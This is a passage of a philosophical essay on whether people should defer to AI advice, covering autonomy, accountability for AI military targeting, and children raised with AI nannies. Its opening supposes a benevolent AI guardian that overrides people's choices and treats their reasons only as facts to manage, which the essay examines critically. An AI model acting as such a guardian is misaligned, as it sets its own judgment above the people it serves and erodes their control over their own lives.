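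A kind guardian might take the objective attitude towards everyone. It would anticipate people's mistakes and prevent them, and would have no more reason to ask a man why he voted as he did than a nurse has to argue with a feverish patient. The man would be well cared for, but his reasons would affect what happened only as facts about him that the guardian took into account.

A change like this doesn't follow from superiority alone. A well-meaning system could ask people for their reasons and sometimes act on them. People could also go on holding each other to account for what they still did, such as keeping promises and raising children. In both cases they would need reasons of their own, and someone who had always followed advice might have very few. By Kittay's argument, people who can't give reasons have the same worth as everyone else, so nobody would lose worth. But people would lose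 a valuable way of relating to each other, one that disabled people have often had to fight for because others assumed they had nothing to say.

For Boyd, the same concern remains when machines make very few mistakes. The council agrees that it certainly matters whether AI systems that select military targets are wrong 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent, but it finds the question of who will answer for the mistakes "just as worrisome". That seems too strong. In 1,000 strikes, the lower rate would mean 1 mistake instead of 100, and the people who would have died in the other 99 would surely rather be alive than have someone answer for their deaths. The concern is more convincing as a demand on the commanders who adopt such a system. They can save those lives and still make sure that someone investigates the remaining mistake and answers for it.

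### Deciding for oneself to defer

Suppose a woman decides, after thinking it over, to follow her AI assistant's advice on her health, money and friendships. She knows its record and would rather spend her time painting. Philosophers disagree about whether she gives up her autonomy. Gerald Dworkin held in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that a patient who would rather simply obey her doctor can be just as autonomous as one who wants to assess his instructions. Marina Oshana, who defends a relational account of autonomy, argued in 1998 that a monk who freely joins an order that then runs his life autonomously chooses to give up his autonomy, even if he is content.

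Even if Oshana is right, the woman may still be entitled to defer to the assistant. The decisions mostly concern her own life, and people respect the monk's choice. She could also defer only on some matters, such as her pension, but not on her friends.

Her choice becomes more doubtful if she can't reverse it. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up permanently. The woman can stop using her assistant whenever she likes, but after thirty years she might no longer trust herself to live without it. She could guard against this by deciding a few important things herself each year. She would also need to make decisions about other people herself. If she served on a jury, the defendant would be entitled to a juror who had listened to the evidence, at least as long as the law promised him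 one.

Even if it is harmless for one person to leave her decisions to an AI assistant, it might not be harmless for everyone to do so. If a thousand painters leave their affairs to an assistant, plenty of other people can still judge policies and notice mistakes, but if the whole country does, nobody is left who can. Each person therefore has some reason to keep up her judgment for the sake of others, as people have reason to vote even though one vote hardly ever decides an election.

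### Deciding for children

A child can't make the woman's choice, because he doesn't yet know what it's like to judge for himself. His parents have to decide for him whether to follow an AI system's advice about his care and, separately, whether to let him grow up relying on such advice.

On the first, the 150 errors matter a great deal. If a system is better than the parents at deciding when a fever needs a doctor, they should normally follow it, because the child would suffer from their mistakes. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* reports that Bostrom takes this reasoning as far as saying that if an AI nanny would raise a child better in every way, each instance of what he calls "D.I.Y. parenting" does the child some harm.

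But a child also has a relationship with his parents, which a nanny can't continue for them. In Bi's interview, Bostrom accepts that replacing a parent with a robot would lose something valuable even if the robot did the job better and nobody noticed the difference. The parents can follow the system's advice on fevers and still read to the child at bedtime, even when the nanny would read better.

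Whether a child learns to judge affects what kind of adult he can become. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Someone who has learned to judge can later choose to defer to AI, but someone who has always deferred may see no reason to learn. Parents therefore have a stronger reason to teach a child to judge than an adult has to keep judging.

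They can't do this without some harm to him. Cosmos Institute's essay says that an adolescent learns from bad decisions what no algorithm can teach, and admits that some of those decisions "do not end well". Parents can reduce the danger by leaving him choices that can't hurt him much, such as how to spend his savings or make up with a friend, and a good assistant could help them pick these choices. Keeping him away from AI altogether would also close off part of his future if everyone around him used it and he never learned how.

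A story in Bostrom's book, as Astral Codex Ten retells it, raises the question of whether to develop someone's abilities if they object. A rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees connect it to an AI that gradually makes it superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have stopped if the heater had objected at the beginning and wanted to remain a heater. Parents overrule a six-year-old who doesn't want to learn to read, and most people think they are right to, partly because he will probably be glad of it later. A boy who would rather ask his AI assistant how to apologise to a friend than work it out for himself is in much the same position.
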